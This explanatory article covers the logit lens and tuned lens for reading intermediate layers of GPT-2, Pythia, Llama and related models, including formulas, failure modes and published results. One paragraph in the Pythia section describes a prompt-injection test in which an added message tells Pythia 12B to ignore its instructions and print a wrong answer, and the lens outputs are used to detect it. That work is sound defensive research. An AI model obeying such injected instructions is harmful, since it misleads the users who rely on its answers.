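# How well the logit lens reads GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT, Pythia and Llama

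## What does the logit lens do, and what counts as a good decoding?

The logit lens is a method for reading the intermediate steps of a language model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers to predict what comes next, and it normally decodes only the last layer's output into a prediction. The logit lens takes the output of an earlier layer and puts it directly through the model's own final decoding stage. This gives a prediction for each layer, which shows how the final prediction develops.

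The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released the year before. The lens needs no training or labelled data, and researchers in interpretability (the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs) soon adopted it. It works much better on some model families than on others. On GPT-2 it produces mostly readable guesses, but on some later models of nearly the same design it produces near-gibberish or repeats the input.

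### From tokens to logits

Language models split text into tokens, which are whole words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. For each token in the text, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. In the largest GPT-2 model, this vector has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Each layer contains an attention sub-layer, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward sub-layer, which processes each position separately.

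A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes from it. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

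The logit lens applies these last steps early:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The logit lens takes the residual stream at layer $\ell$, normalizes it the way the model normalizes its last vector, and scores it against every token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula from the full computation. The model's real output is $\text{Norm}(h_\ell + \text{all later updates})\,W_U$, and the lens sets the later updates to zero, which leaves $\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$. Some papers treat vectors as columns and write the same product in reverse order, as *Silent Dissent* (2026) does with $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$ for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. At the last layer there are no later updates, so the lens reproduces the model's output exactly, and agreement there is not evidence that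 the lens works.

The logit lens is a fixed decoder because it uses the same normalization and the same matrix at every layer.

### The parts that differ between models

"Norm" stands for one of two operations. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $g$ and a learned shift $c$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + c$$

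RMSNorm divides the entries by their root mean square and applies the scale, without subtracting the mean or adding a shift. With either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, multiplying $h$ by ten leaves the result practically unchanged, so the lens's output depends almost entirely on the direction of the residual stream, not its length.

Models also differ in where they normalize. In a pre-LN model, each sub-layer works on a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the raw stream, $h + F(\text{Norm}(h))$. The stream stays unnormalized until the final normalization, which the lens reuses. In a post-LN model, the normalization comes after the addition, $\text{Norm}(h + F(h))$, so every sub-layer rescales the output of the earlier ones. Belrose and colleagues designed their work for pre-LN models, where it is more accurate to treat the residual stream as a running sum.

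Models also differ in their unembedding matrix, $W_U$. In a model with tied embeddings, $W_U$ is the transpose of the embedding matrix, $W_U = W_E^\top$, while an untied model learns the two matrices separately. In GPT-2, which is tied, decoding the raw input vector gives back roughly the input token because the lens undoes the lookup that produced the vector. This is not guaranteed in an untied model.

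| Family | First release | Sizes (parameters) | Embeddings | Normalization | Position encoding | Training data | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 124M–1.5B | tied | LayerNorm, pre-LN | learned absolute | WebText (web pages linked from Reddit) | 50,257 |
| GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | 2021 | 125M–2.7B | tied | LayerNorm, pre-LN | learned absolute | the Pile | 50,257 |
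| OPT (Meta) | 2022 | 125M–175B | tied | LayerNorm, pre-LN; 350M is post-LN | learned absolute | RoBERTa's data, part of the Pile, Reddit | 50,272 |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 2022 | 560M–176B | tied | LayerNorm, pre-LN, plus one after the embedding | ALiBi | ROOTS (multilingual) | 250,680 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 2023 | 70M–12B | untied | LayerNorm, pre-LN | rotary | the Pile | about 50,000 |
| Llama (Meta) | 2023 | 1B–405B | untied; Llama 3.2 1B and 3B are tied | RMSNorm, pre-LN | rotary | mostly public web text; exact mix unpublished after the first version | 32,000; 128,256 from Llama 3 |

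Position encoding is how a model represents word order. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT add a learned position vector to each token's vector, so the residual stream contains position information from the start. ALiBi and rotary encoding act inside attention instead. ALiBi lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows, and rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares.

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo match in every architectural column of the table. They differ in training data and in one design choice that the table omits. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, GPT-Neo alternates layers of global and local attention, and the local layers have a window of 256 tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-Neo's embeddings as tied "for smaller sizes", which include the 2.7B model that it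 compares with Pythia. It lists all eight sizes of Pythia, as well as Llama 3, as untied. Pythia shares its architecture with GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-Neo's larger successor. EasyDeL's *gpt neox configuration* gives that architecture separate embeddings by default, with rotary encoding on a quarter of the dimensions in each attention head.

Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json* turns off the setting that places normalization before attention, which is on by default for OPT models. The same file sets the word vectors to 512 numbers and the residual stream to 1,024, so a logit lens for OPT 350M needs an extra projection before it can score tokens. Results from this model are therefore little guide to the rest of the family. Every size of BLOOM has an additional LayerNorm directly after the embedding, which the developers added to keep training stable, according to *BLOOM* (2022). BLOOM's vocabulary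 is five times the size of GPT-2's because the training text, according to *BLOOM+1* (2022), covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

### The tuned lens

A bad decoding can have two causes. The layer may hold nothing about the next token yet, or it may hold the information in a form that the final decoder cannot use. To separate them, Belrose and colleagues put a small trained correction in front of the same decoder and called the result the tuned lens:

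$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own affine map, made up of a square matrix $A_\ell$, which can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates of the residual stream, and a constant vector $b_\ell$. The language model stays frozen. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and takes 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens, about 66 million tokens in all. The maps for all layers of one model take under an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

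The training target is the model's own final distribution. The true next token plays no part. For each position, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the final distribution $p$ to the lens's distribution $q$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. Training the correction to match the model's output avoids rewarding it for supplying knowledge of language that the model lacks, which could have happened if the target were the true next token.

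The tuned lens is therefore useful for diagnosing the logit lens's failures. If the tuned lens decodes a layer well and the logit lens does not, the information is present in a form an affine map can recover, and the logit lens fails because its decoder is fixed. If both fail, the information may be missing or may be in a form no affine map can recover. There is some evidence that the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. When Belrose and colleagues erased directions from layer 18 of Pythia 410M one at a time, the damage to the lens's output and the damage to the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

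The J-lens in *Silent Dissent* is a newer, related method that doesn't need training to match the model's output. It replaces $A_\ell$ with the average derivative of the last layer's vector with respect to layer $\ell$'s vector, estimated on ordinary text. Most comparisons across the six families predate the J-lens and use the tuned lens.

### What a decoded layer can look like

People hope the logit lens will produce a plausible continuation of the text. In nostalgebraist's plots for GPT-2, the text "We train GPT-3, an" gave "enormous" and "massive" at intermediate layers. Neither was the actual next token, but both fit the sentence. Such a decoding depends on the context and is a prediction of the next token.

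At some layers, the logit lens returns the input token itself. This is easy to mistake for a good decoding because the token is relevant and often gets a high probability, but the model's task at each position is to predict the next token. Belrose and colleagues found this pattern in BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M.

Other layers give the same few frequent tokens ("the", a comma, "of") nearly everywhere, and some give rare tokens unrelated to the text, such as "Garland", nostalgebraist's example from early GPT-2 layers. Whether the tokens are frequent or rare can depend more on the decoder than on the layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) ranked tokens by their frequency in English Wikipedia, then decoded GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B layer by layer. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top guesses at Pythia's first layer came from the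 ten most common tokens. With the logit lens, early layers gave mostly tokens from outside the most common thousand. They attribute these rare tokens, probably correctly, to the fact that nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside the most common thousand, so a wrong guess will usually be a rare token.

The frequent tokens are harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues read them as the model's own early guesses, made before much context has arrived. To test whether they appear because KL training favours frequent tokens, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top guess in early layers. This is decent evidence that the guesses aren't an artefact of the loss weighting, but they may still come from the lens rather than the model. The constant $b_\ell$ can push every decoding towards common words whatever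 the layer contains, and when a layer has no usable context, predicting common words is close to the best the training objective allows.

### Measures, and what each one misses

The simplest measure is whether the layer's highest-scoring token matches the model's final prediction. This is easy to plot, but it ignores everything below first place, so a layer that ranks the final prediction second counts the same as one that ranks it last.

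Ranks solve this problem. *interpreting GPT* takes the token that the model finally puts first and records its rank at each earlier layer. But a token can rank high, say 5th out of 50,257, just because it is common. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, about a third of Pythia 6.9B's final predictions were among the ten most common tokens. A decoder that always ranked those ten first, whatever the text, would have the final prediction in its top ten about a third of the time. The thousand most common tokens make up some 60 to 65% of the Wikipedia text, so a decoder that always ranked those first would have the true next token in its top thousand at most positions.

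KL divergence to the final output compares whole distributions, so it is less likely to mislead. But because it is a single number, it doesn't show whether a bad layer echoed the input or produced noise. It is also not a distance metric. nostalgebraist first used it to argue that GPT-2 discards its input after a single layer, since the divergence from the final output drops sharply there. Commenters suggested measuring from the input instead, and the jump was far smaller.

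Lens perplexity measures how badly a layer's distribution predicts the true next token. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability given to that token, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a uniform choice among 100 tokens. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary scores 50,257, and a lens can score worse than that by putting nearly all its probability on wrong tokens, as happens when it repeats the input. Perplexity depends on the quality of the model as well as the lens, so a layer that perfectly matches the model's final prediction still scores badly if that prediction is wrong.

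Lens bias measures how much a lens over-produces some tokens regardless of context. It is the KL divergence between the layer's average distribution over many positions and the model's average final distribution over the same positions. For scale, Belrose and colleagues put the bias of Pythia 160M's final output relative to Pythia 12B's at 0.0068 bits. A lens can have low bias and still read individual prompts badly. If the model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% after one prompt, and the reverse after another, a lens that gives 50/50 both times has zero bias because the averages agree. But its output doesn't distinguish the two prompts, and its KL divergence on each is about 0.53 bits.

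That example suggests comparing any layer's decoding with a constant decoder that always outputs the model's average distribution. The constant decoder's mean KL divergence equals the information that the context carries about the model's prediction (0.53 bits in the toy case). A lens with a higher divergence is worse than a decoder that ignores the layer, even if some of its guesses look sensible. A good decoding should have a lower divergence than the constant decoder and low bias, and its top guesses should change with the text and be candidates for the next token.

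Even then, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and information that the model relies on in later layers may never appear as a top-ranked token. All the measures above compare outputs, so they don't show that the model uses what the lens displays. Showing that takes an intervention, such as the erasure test on Pythia 410M.

Comparisons between model families need care because the published numbers do not all come from the same test. Belrose and colleagues evaluated most models on held-out text from their own training data, but used the Pile for GPT-2 and BLOOM, whose validation sets are not public. They also included the model's last layer in the decoder for GPT-Neo, a variant known as the extended logit lens, but not for GPT-2, OPT or Pythia. Finally, perplexity per token depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text, and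 BLOOM's splits it differently from GPT-2's.

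## Why should the final decoder work on earlier layers, and what can break it?

During training, the final decoder receives only the last layer's vector, so it is not obvious that it should produce anything sensible from an earlier layer's vector. Whether it does depends on what the layers in between add.

### What the logit lens leaves out

Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so the last vector $h_L$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ plus every later update:

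$$h_L = h_\ell + S_\ell, \qquad S_\ell = \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

The logit lens sets $S_\ell$ to zero. Without normalization, the model's logits are $h_\ell W_U + S_\ell W_U$, so the lens's error is exactly the second term.

A large $S_\ell$ is harmless if it points in the same direction as $h_\ell$, because the later layers then only lengthen the vector, and the final normalization removes the difference in length. The lens is badly wrong when the later updates are large and change the residual stream's direction.

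Some of this error is unavoidable because later layers add information, for example by bringing in an earlier word through attention. But part of $S_\ell$ may be the same for every text. Training does not require the updates to average to zero, since only their total reaches the decoder. If early layers add a fixed vector and late layers subtract it, the model's output is unaffected, but every lens reading taken between those layers includes the vector. Belrose and colleagues therefore call zero a "somewhat arbitrary" choice for $S_\ell$. They first replace it with a learned constant $b_\ell$, then add a matrix to get the tuned lens.

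The matrix lets the estimate of the missing updates depend on the layer's contents. If $S_\ell \approx B_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, then $h_L \approx (I + B_\ell)h_\ell + b_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the correction this way, and setting $B_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to zero gives the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) likewise describes the logit lens as the J-lens with its average derivative set to $I$.

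Applying no correction for later layers is still the right choice for some questions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) studies how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly. It uses the logit lens because the tuned lens's correction would hide that distance.

### Why layers might share a basis

The logit lens works best if all layers use the same basis, so that a direction that means "the next token is *dog*" at the last layer means roughly the same thing in earlier layers. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect this.

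The first reason is the residual connection. Each layer computes $x + f(x)$, so a layer whose $f$ outputs zero passes its input on unchanged. The basis therefore stays the same from layer to layer unless the model learns to change it.

The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a change needs a weight of 1. Making it in one layer gives a penalty of $1^2 = 1$, but spreading it over ten layers with weights of 0.1 gives a penalty of $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$. Weight decay should therefore favour many small changes, which leave neighbouring layers with similar vectors.

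This arithmetic overstates how much weight decay favors spreading a change across a transformer's layers, because the update from a feed-forward sub-layer grows with the product of two weight matrices. If we take one weight from each matrix, a change of size 1 needs two weights of 1, for a penalty of 2. Ten changes of size 0.1 each need two weights of about 0.316, and the total penalty is also 2. Weight decay still discourages unnecessary movement, but in this simple case the penalty is the same however many layers share the change.

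The two reasons have better theoretical support in combination. In *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, Gai and Zhang (2021) derive a bound on how far the layers of a residual network move their inputs, and the bound shrinks with the weights. A plain network has no such bound, because a plain layer with zero weights sends every vector to zero and so moves it by its full length. *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks* (2020) found a strong correlation between low movement and good test performance in residual networks. Neither result concerns language models.

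*Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) also gives a theoretical counterexample to gradual change. It analyses leaky ResNets, in which the old state fades across layers. In very deep ones, the optimal path moves quickly into a low-dimensional representation, stays there for most of the layers, and then moves quickly to the output. A language model that did this could be unreadable through most of its middle layers.

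### Evidence that layers refine a shared representation

The idea that successive layers refine estimates of the same features is older than the logit lens. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed it to explain why residual networks don't behave like a hierarchy of ever more abstract features. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made it precise by expanding the loss $\mathcal{L}$ around an earlier layer:

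$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_\ell) + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_k)}{\partial h_k}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(h_\ell)$ is the loss from feeding layer $\ell$ straight into the final classifier, which is what a logit lens does. Each update that points against the gradient lowers this loss, so training encourages layers to improve a prediction that the final classifier can already decode. However, the approximation only holds for small updates. Training also lowers only the total, so one layer can make the decoded prediction worse if a later layer makes up for it.

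Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. On average, the updates in every block pointed against the gradient, and they did so more strongly in later blocks. Three years before nostalgebraist's post, they also attached the classifier to earlier blocks in the last stage of the network, and accuracy rose gradually from block to block. But in two of their four architectures, the first few blocks made large updates, changing the vector by up to twice its own length.

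Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B, with similar results. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in size, but those between random vectors of that dimension rarely exceed 0.0006. They also removed layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Removing any other layer barely raised the perplexity.

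The removal test is good evidence that neighbouring layers share a basis, because layer 11 could not otherwise use layer 9's output. It is weaker evidence for the logit lens, which requires layer 9 to share a basis with the last layer.

### A model that the lens cannot read

nostalgebraist also describes a model that would defeat the lens. Suppose each layer rotates its input by some arbitrary amount before doing anything else, and its weights compensate for the rotation. The model computes the same function as GPT-2 and loses no information, but its intermediate vectors make no sense to the final decoder.

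Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) built such models from OPT and Llama 2 in *SliceGPT*, as a step towards making the models smaller. They first absorbed LayerNorm's learned scale and mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which leaves RMSNorm. Because a rotation before RMSNorm has the same effect as one after it, they could then rotate everything written to the residual stream by a matrix $Q$, and undo the rotation wherever a layer or the decoder reads from the stream, without changing the model's output.

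A single rotation shared by the whole model does not affect the logit lens, because the decoder undoes it at every layer. A rotation can break the logit lens only if it differs between layers. Ashkboos and colleagues used different rotations at different layers, but they had to insert an extra matrix, $Q_{\ell-1}^\top Q_\ell$, into each residual connection. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share the same rotation to preserve the computation exactly.

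An ordinary layer could still learn to rotate its input by computing the rotated vector minus the original as its update. For a 90° turn, this update would be about 1.4 times as long as the vector, so residual connections and weight decay make a sudden rotation unlikely. They do much less to prevent a slow one, because a 3° turn takes an update only about 5% as long as the vector, and thirty such turns in the same plane add up to 90°. Neighbouring layers would look almost identical, but the final decoder would still misread the early ones. This is known as representational drift, and Belrose and colleagues found signs of it in Pythia 12B.

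Ashkboos and colleagues used different rotations because the signals at different blocks "were not aligned". This is only weak evidence of drift, because they compared the directions in which the vectors varied most, and these can change between layers even if each token keeps its own direction.

Readability therefore results from training, and the architecture does not require it. The training loss depends only on the final output, and two models with the same output can have completely different logit lens readings.

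### A three-token example

A model with two-dimensional vectors and three tokens can show these errors. It has no normalization, and its unembedding vectors are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). The model's final vector for some text is (2, 0). In this example, an earlier layer already holds that vector, but either with an offset of (0, 5), which later layers remove, or rotated by 90°.

| Vector given to the decoder | Logits for A, B, C | Top guess |
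|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the final vector | 2, 0, −2 | A, probability 0.87 |
| (2, 5), with the offset | 2, 5, −7 | B, probability 0.95 |
| (0, 2), rotated | 0, 2, −2 | B, probability 0.87 |

The lens is confidently wrong in both cases, and we cannot tell why from its output alone. The two cases need different repairs. Subtracting (0, 5) corrects the offset for every text.

Adding a constant cannot correct the rotation for both texts. Suppose a second text has the final vector (0, 2), for which the model predicts B. The rotation turns this vector into (−2, 0), and the lens gives C. If we add a constant $(a, b)$ to both rotated vectors, the lens gives A for the first text only if $a - b > 2$ and B for the second only if $a - b < 2$, so no constant works for both. A matrix that reverses the rotation recovers both original vectors exactly.

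The tuned lens has a matrix and a constant, so it can correct either error. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, defines the J-lens with only a matrix and presents it as a correction for coordinates that change between layers. The J-lens would correct the rotation here but not the offset. Subtracting a constant has a derivative of $I$, so for the offset the J-lens would give the same wrong answer as the logit lens.

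### Outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with far larger values or variance than the rest, are a third cause of failure. In theory, no coordinate of the residual stream is special, but *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) notes that some basis is weakly privileged in practice. Belrose and colleagues point out that outliers tend to be unevenly spread across layers. An earlier layer may therefore contain an outlier that the final decoder was not fitted to, or lack one that it depends on.

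Normalization makes this worse. If we restore RMSNorm and add a third coordinate whose unembedding weights are all zero, the toy model's vector (2, 0, 0) normalizes to about (1.73, 0, 0), and A gets a probability of 0.83. With an outlier of 100 in the third coordinate, the normalized vector is about (0.03, 0, 1.73), and A's probability falls to 0.34, barely above an even split. A is still the top guess, but B would win if its unembedding vector had even 0.1 in the third coordinate.

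In other cases, the last layer has the outlier and an earlier layer lacks it. The earlier layer's logits then come out about 50 times larger than the decoder's usual ones, so a wrong top guess gets nearly all the probability and lens perplexity becomes very high. A matrix applied before the normalization can fix the outlier of 100 by shrinking its coordinate.

### Lost, unreadable or not there yet

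The layer may still contain the answer despite these errors. A rotation or a fixed offset can be undone exactly, and the outlier leaves the other coordinates intact. A layer loses information only if it turns different vectors into the same one. For example, if it turned both (2, 0) and (0, 2) into (1, 1), no decoder could tell which text had produced that vector.

In a transformer, a layer's vector can also lack the answer because the answer is still at another position. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the logit lens ranked it low until the last few layers. Two explanations fit this result. Earlier layers may have held "plasma" at that position in a form that the decoder could not read, or attention may have copied it from the first occurrence only in those last layers,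 in which case the earlier low rankings were accurate.

A better decoder helps only when a layer contains information that the logit lens can't read, and if the better decoder fails too, the information may still be there. The J-lens can read some layers that the logit lens cannot, but in Anthropic's experiments its output was still noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Those layers could encode information in a form that no single matrix can translate, or they could have not yet computed much about what comes next.

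## How clean are the decodings in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama?

The logit lens works on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but not at every layer. In GPT-2 and Llama, it gives readable predictions from about the middle of the model onwards. In Pythia, its quality varies between models, even though they share a design and training data. The tuned lens does better in all three families, so at least some of the logit lens's errors come from its decoder.

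### GPT-2

The main example in *interpreting GPT* is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which nostalgebraist ran through the largest GPT-2 model. The plots show the lens's top guess at 20 consecutive positions, for every other one of the 48 layers. Some very early layers gave nonsense. Later layers first gave what the post calls "shallow guesses", which had the right part of speech or style, and then gave better guesses. Some positions skipped one of these stages.

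Many of the wrong guesses are plausible. After "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor", which completes "autoreceptor", before it reached the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" where the abstract has "billion". The model's final prediction was a comma, so the intermediate guess was arguably better. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually among the top candidates, though often not first.

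nostalgebraist also tried a text that repeats itself exactly, over and over. The lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the model, even after several rounds. As with the "plasma" example, the plots cannot settle whether the lower layers lacked the pattern or held it in an unreadable form.

GPT-2's early layers almost never returned the input token. Returning it is the typical failure in BLOOM and OPT 125M. But the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, well above a random token. The first "plasma" in the earlier example kept an especially high rank. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not fit this explanation.

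These plots cover very little text. Belrose and colleagues measured lens perplexity on 16.4 million tokens for several sizes of GPT-2 and concluded that the logit lens works "reasonably well" on this family, meaning that its predictions converge fairly steadily towards the model's output. The tuned lens still had much lower perplexity, so "reasonably well" is relative to families such as GPT-Neo and doesn't imply that the logit lens recovers most of what GPT-2's layers contain.

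Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested whether the decodings are good enough to perform a task. They gave models a prompt with labelled examples, such as sentences marked as positive or negative, and a new sentence to classify, and used the logit lens to read the model's answer at each layer. Across 14 datasets, the lens at layer 30 of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the full model. The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points, so the last 18 layers made no measurable difference to accuracy.

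This is good evidence that layer 30 holds the answer in a form the final decoder can use. However, the test is easier than ordinary next-token prediction. It compares only the probabilities of the possible labels, so it does not matter if the lens gives most of its probability to unrelated words. Halawi and colleagues also calibrated the scores. In two-label tasks, they counted the correct label as chosen if its probability was above its own median across the dataset. This removes any constant preference for one label, which is one of the errors that lens bias produces. GPT-2 XL is also a weak classifier on these tasks, so the lens had little accuracy to lose.

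### Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B

Pythia allows a better-controlled comparison because its models differ mainly in size. Belrose and colleagues included GPT-NeoX-20B, which is not officially part of the suite, because it has the same architecture, training data and codebase. They plotted the perplexity of the logit lens and the tuned lens at each layer of each model, using held-out text from the Pile. The tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout, and its curves were more alike across the models.

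Lens perplexity also depends on how well each model predicts text, so some variation between models would appear with any lens. But the tuned lens decoded the same layers, models and text, so differences in model quality affected its results too. The extra variation under the logit lens must therefore come from how well its fixed decoder suits each model's earlier layers.

This variation can't come from the training data or from architectural features that differ between families, such as tied embeddings or the type of normalization, because all these models share them. The remaining possible causes are model size, the training settings that change with size, and chance, since each model starts from different random weights. Belrose and colleagues did not separate these causes, which would take several training runs of the same size with different random seeds.

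This makes comparisons between families harder to interpret. If the logit lens works better on one Pythia model than on one model from another family, the gap may be no larger than the gap between two Pythia models. We need results from several sizes of model in a family to support a claim about the whole family.

Perplexity does not show how much these errors matter in practice. Belrose and colleagues used both lenses on Pythia 12B to estimate how difficult a question is for the model. They measured the prediction depth, which is the number of layers after which the model's top answer stops changing. They compared this with the point in training at which the model's final answer to the same question stopped changing. If hard questions take longer to learn and need more layers, the two numbers should be positively correlated.

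The correlation was positive on all eleven reported tasks with the tuned lens and on nine with the logit lens. The tuned lens had the higher correlation on eight of the eleven.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| WinoGrande (what a sentence's missing word refers to) | 0.517 | 0.537 |
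| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 0.156 | 0.347 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 0.585 | −0.340 |

The choice of lens makes little difference on PiQA, ARC-Easy and WinoGrande, but on QQP the logit lens would lead to the opposite conclusion. Its output contains no sign of this, so a researcher who tried it only on PiQA would have no reason to expect the failure on QQP.

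A test on prompt injection gave similarly uneven results. Belrose and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and added a message telling Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each possible answer at every layer and ran two standard outlier detectors, trained only on normal prompts, on the results. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more unusual than a random normal prompt, so 0.5 is chance. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, and the other scored 0.99 and 0.89. But on SciQ, a set of science questions, both detectors did better with the logit lens.

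Belrose and colleagues also checked whether each lens responds to changes in the same way as the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten directions that most affected the lens with values from a different text, then compared the change in the lens's output with the change in the model's. The two changes matched better in later layers. At every layer, they matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, so the logit lens is a less reliable guide to what an intervention will do.

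In the early layers of Pythia 6.9B, the logit lens gives common tokens far less probability than the model's final output does. Gupta and colleagues measured this error by averaging the probability that the lens gave each token in the vocabulary at four intermediate layers. The gap shrank in later layers. The result fits their finding that rare tokens dominate the lens's top guesses in early layers. The absence of "the" from an early decoding is therefore weak evidence about whether the layer favours it.

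### LLaMA 13B and Vicuna

For the first version of Llama, Belrose and colleagues report logit lens results for Vicuna 13B, which other researchers fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B to follow instructions and hold conversations. They compared Vicuna's logit lens with two tuned lenses, one trained on Vicuna and the other on LLaMA. They copied the LLaMA lens's affine maps over unchanged but used Vicuna's own unembedding matrix.

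The copied lens substantially outperformed the logit lens. On conversations, it did as well as the lens trained on Vicuna. On RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training data, its KL divergence from the model's output was 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the Vicuna-trained lens at the worst layer. That is a noticeable loss, equal to 1.2 bits per token if a token is four bytes.

A correction learned on LLaMA therefore also removes most of the logit lens's error on Vicuna, probably because the mismatch between the middle layers and the final decoder arises in pretraining and fine-tuning leaves most of it in place. If so, Vicuna's logit lens results are a reasonable stand-in for those of LLaMA 13B.

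### Llama 2

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what the logit lens shows in Llama. The researchers investigated whether Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English, uses English internally when it works in other languages. They studied the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers.

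Wendler and colleagues used prompts with one obvious next word. In the translation task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and an opening quotation mark, so the correct next token is 花. In the repetition task, the model only has to copy a Chinese word, and in the cloze task it fills in the missing word of a sentence. The researchers chose Chinese words that are a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation, so they could read the probability of both versions from the lens at each layer.

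In the first half of the layers, neither 花 nor "flower" received any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. It later fell, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. The translation and cloze tasks showed this pattern at all three model sizes. For translation into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues divide the 70-billion-parameter model into three phases:

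| Layers | Entropy of the decoded distribution | More probable version | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. An entropy of 14 bits is equivalent to a uniform choice among about 16,000 tokens, or half of Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary, while 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to a uniform choice among two to four tokens.

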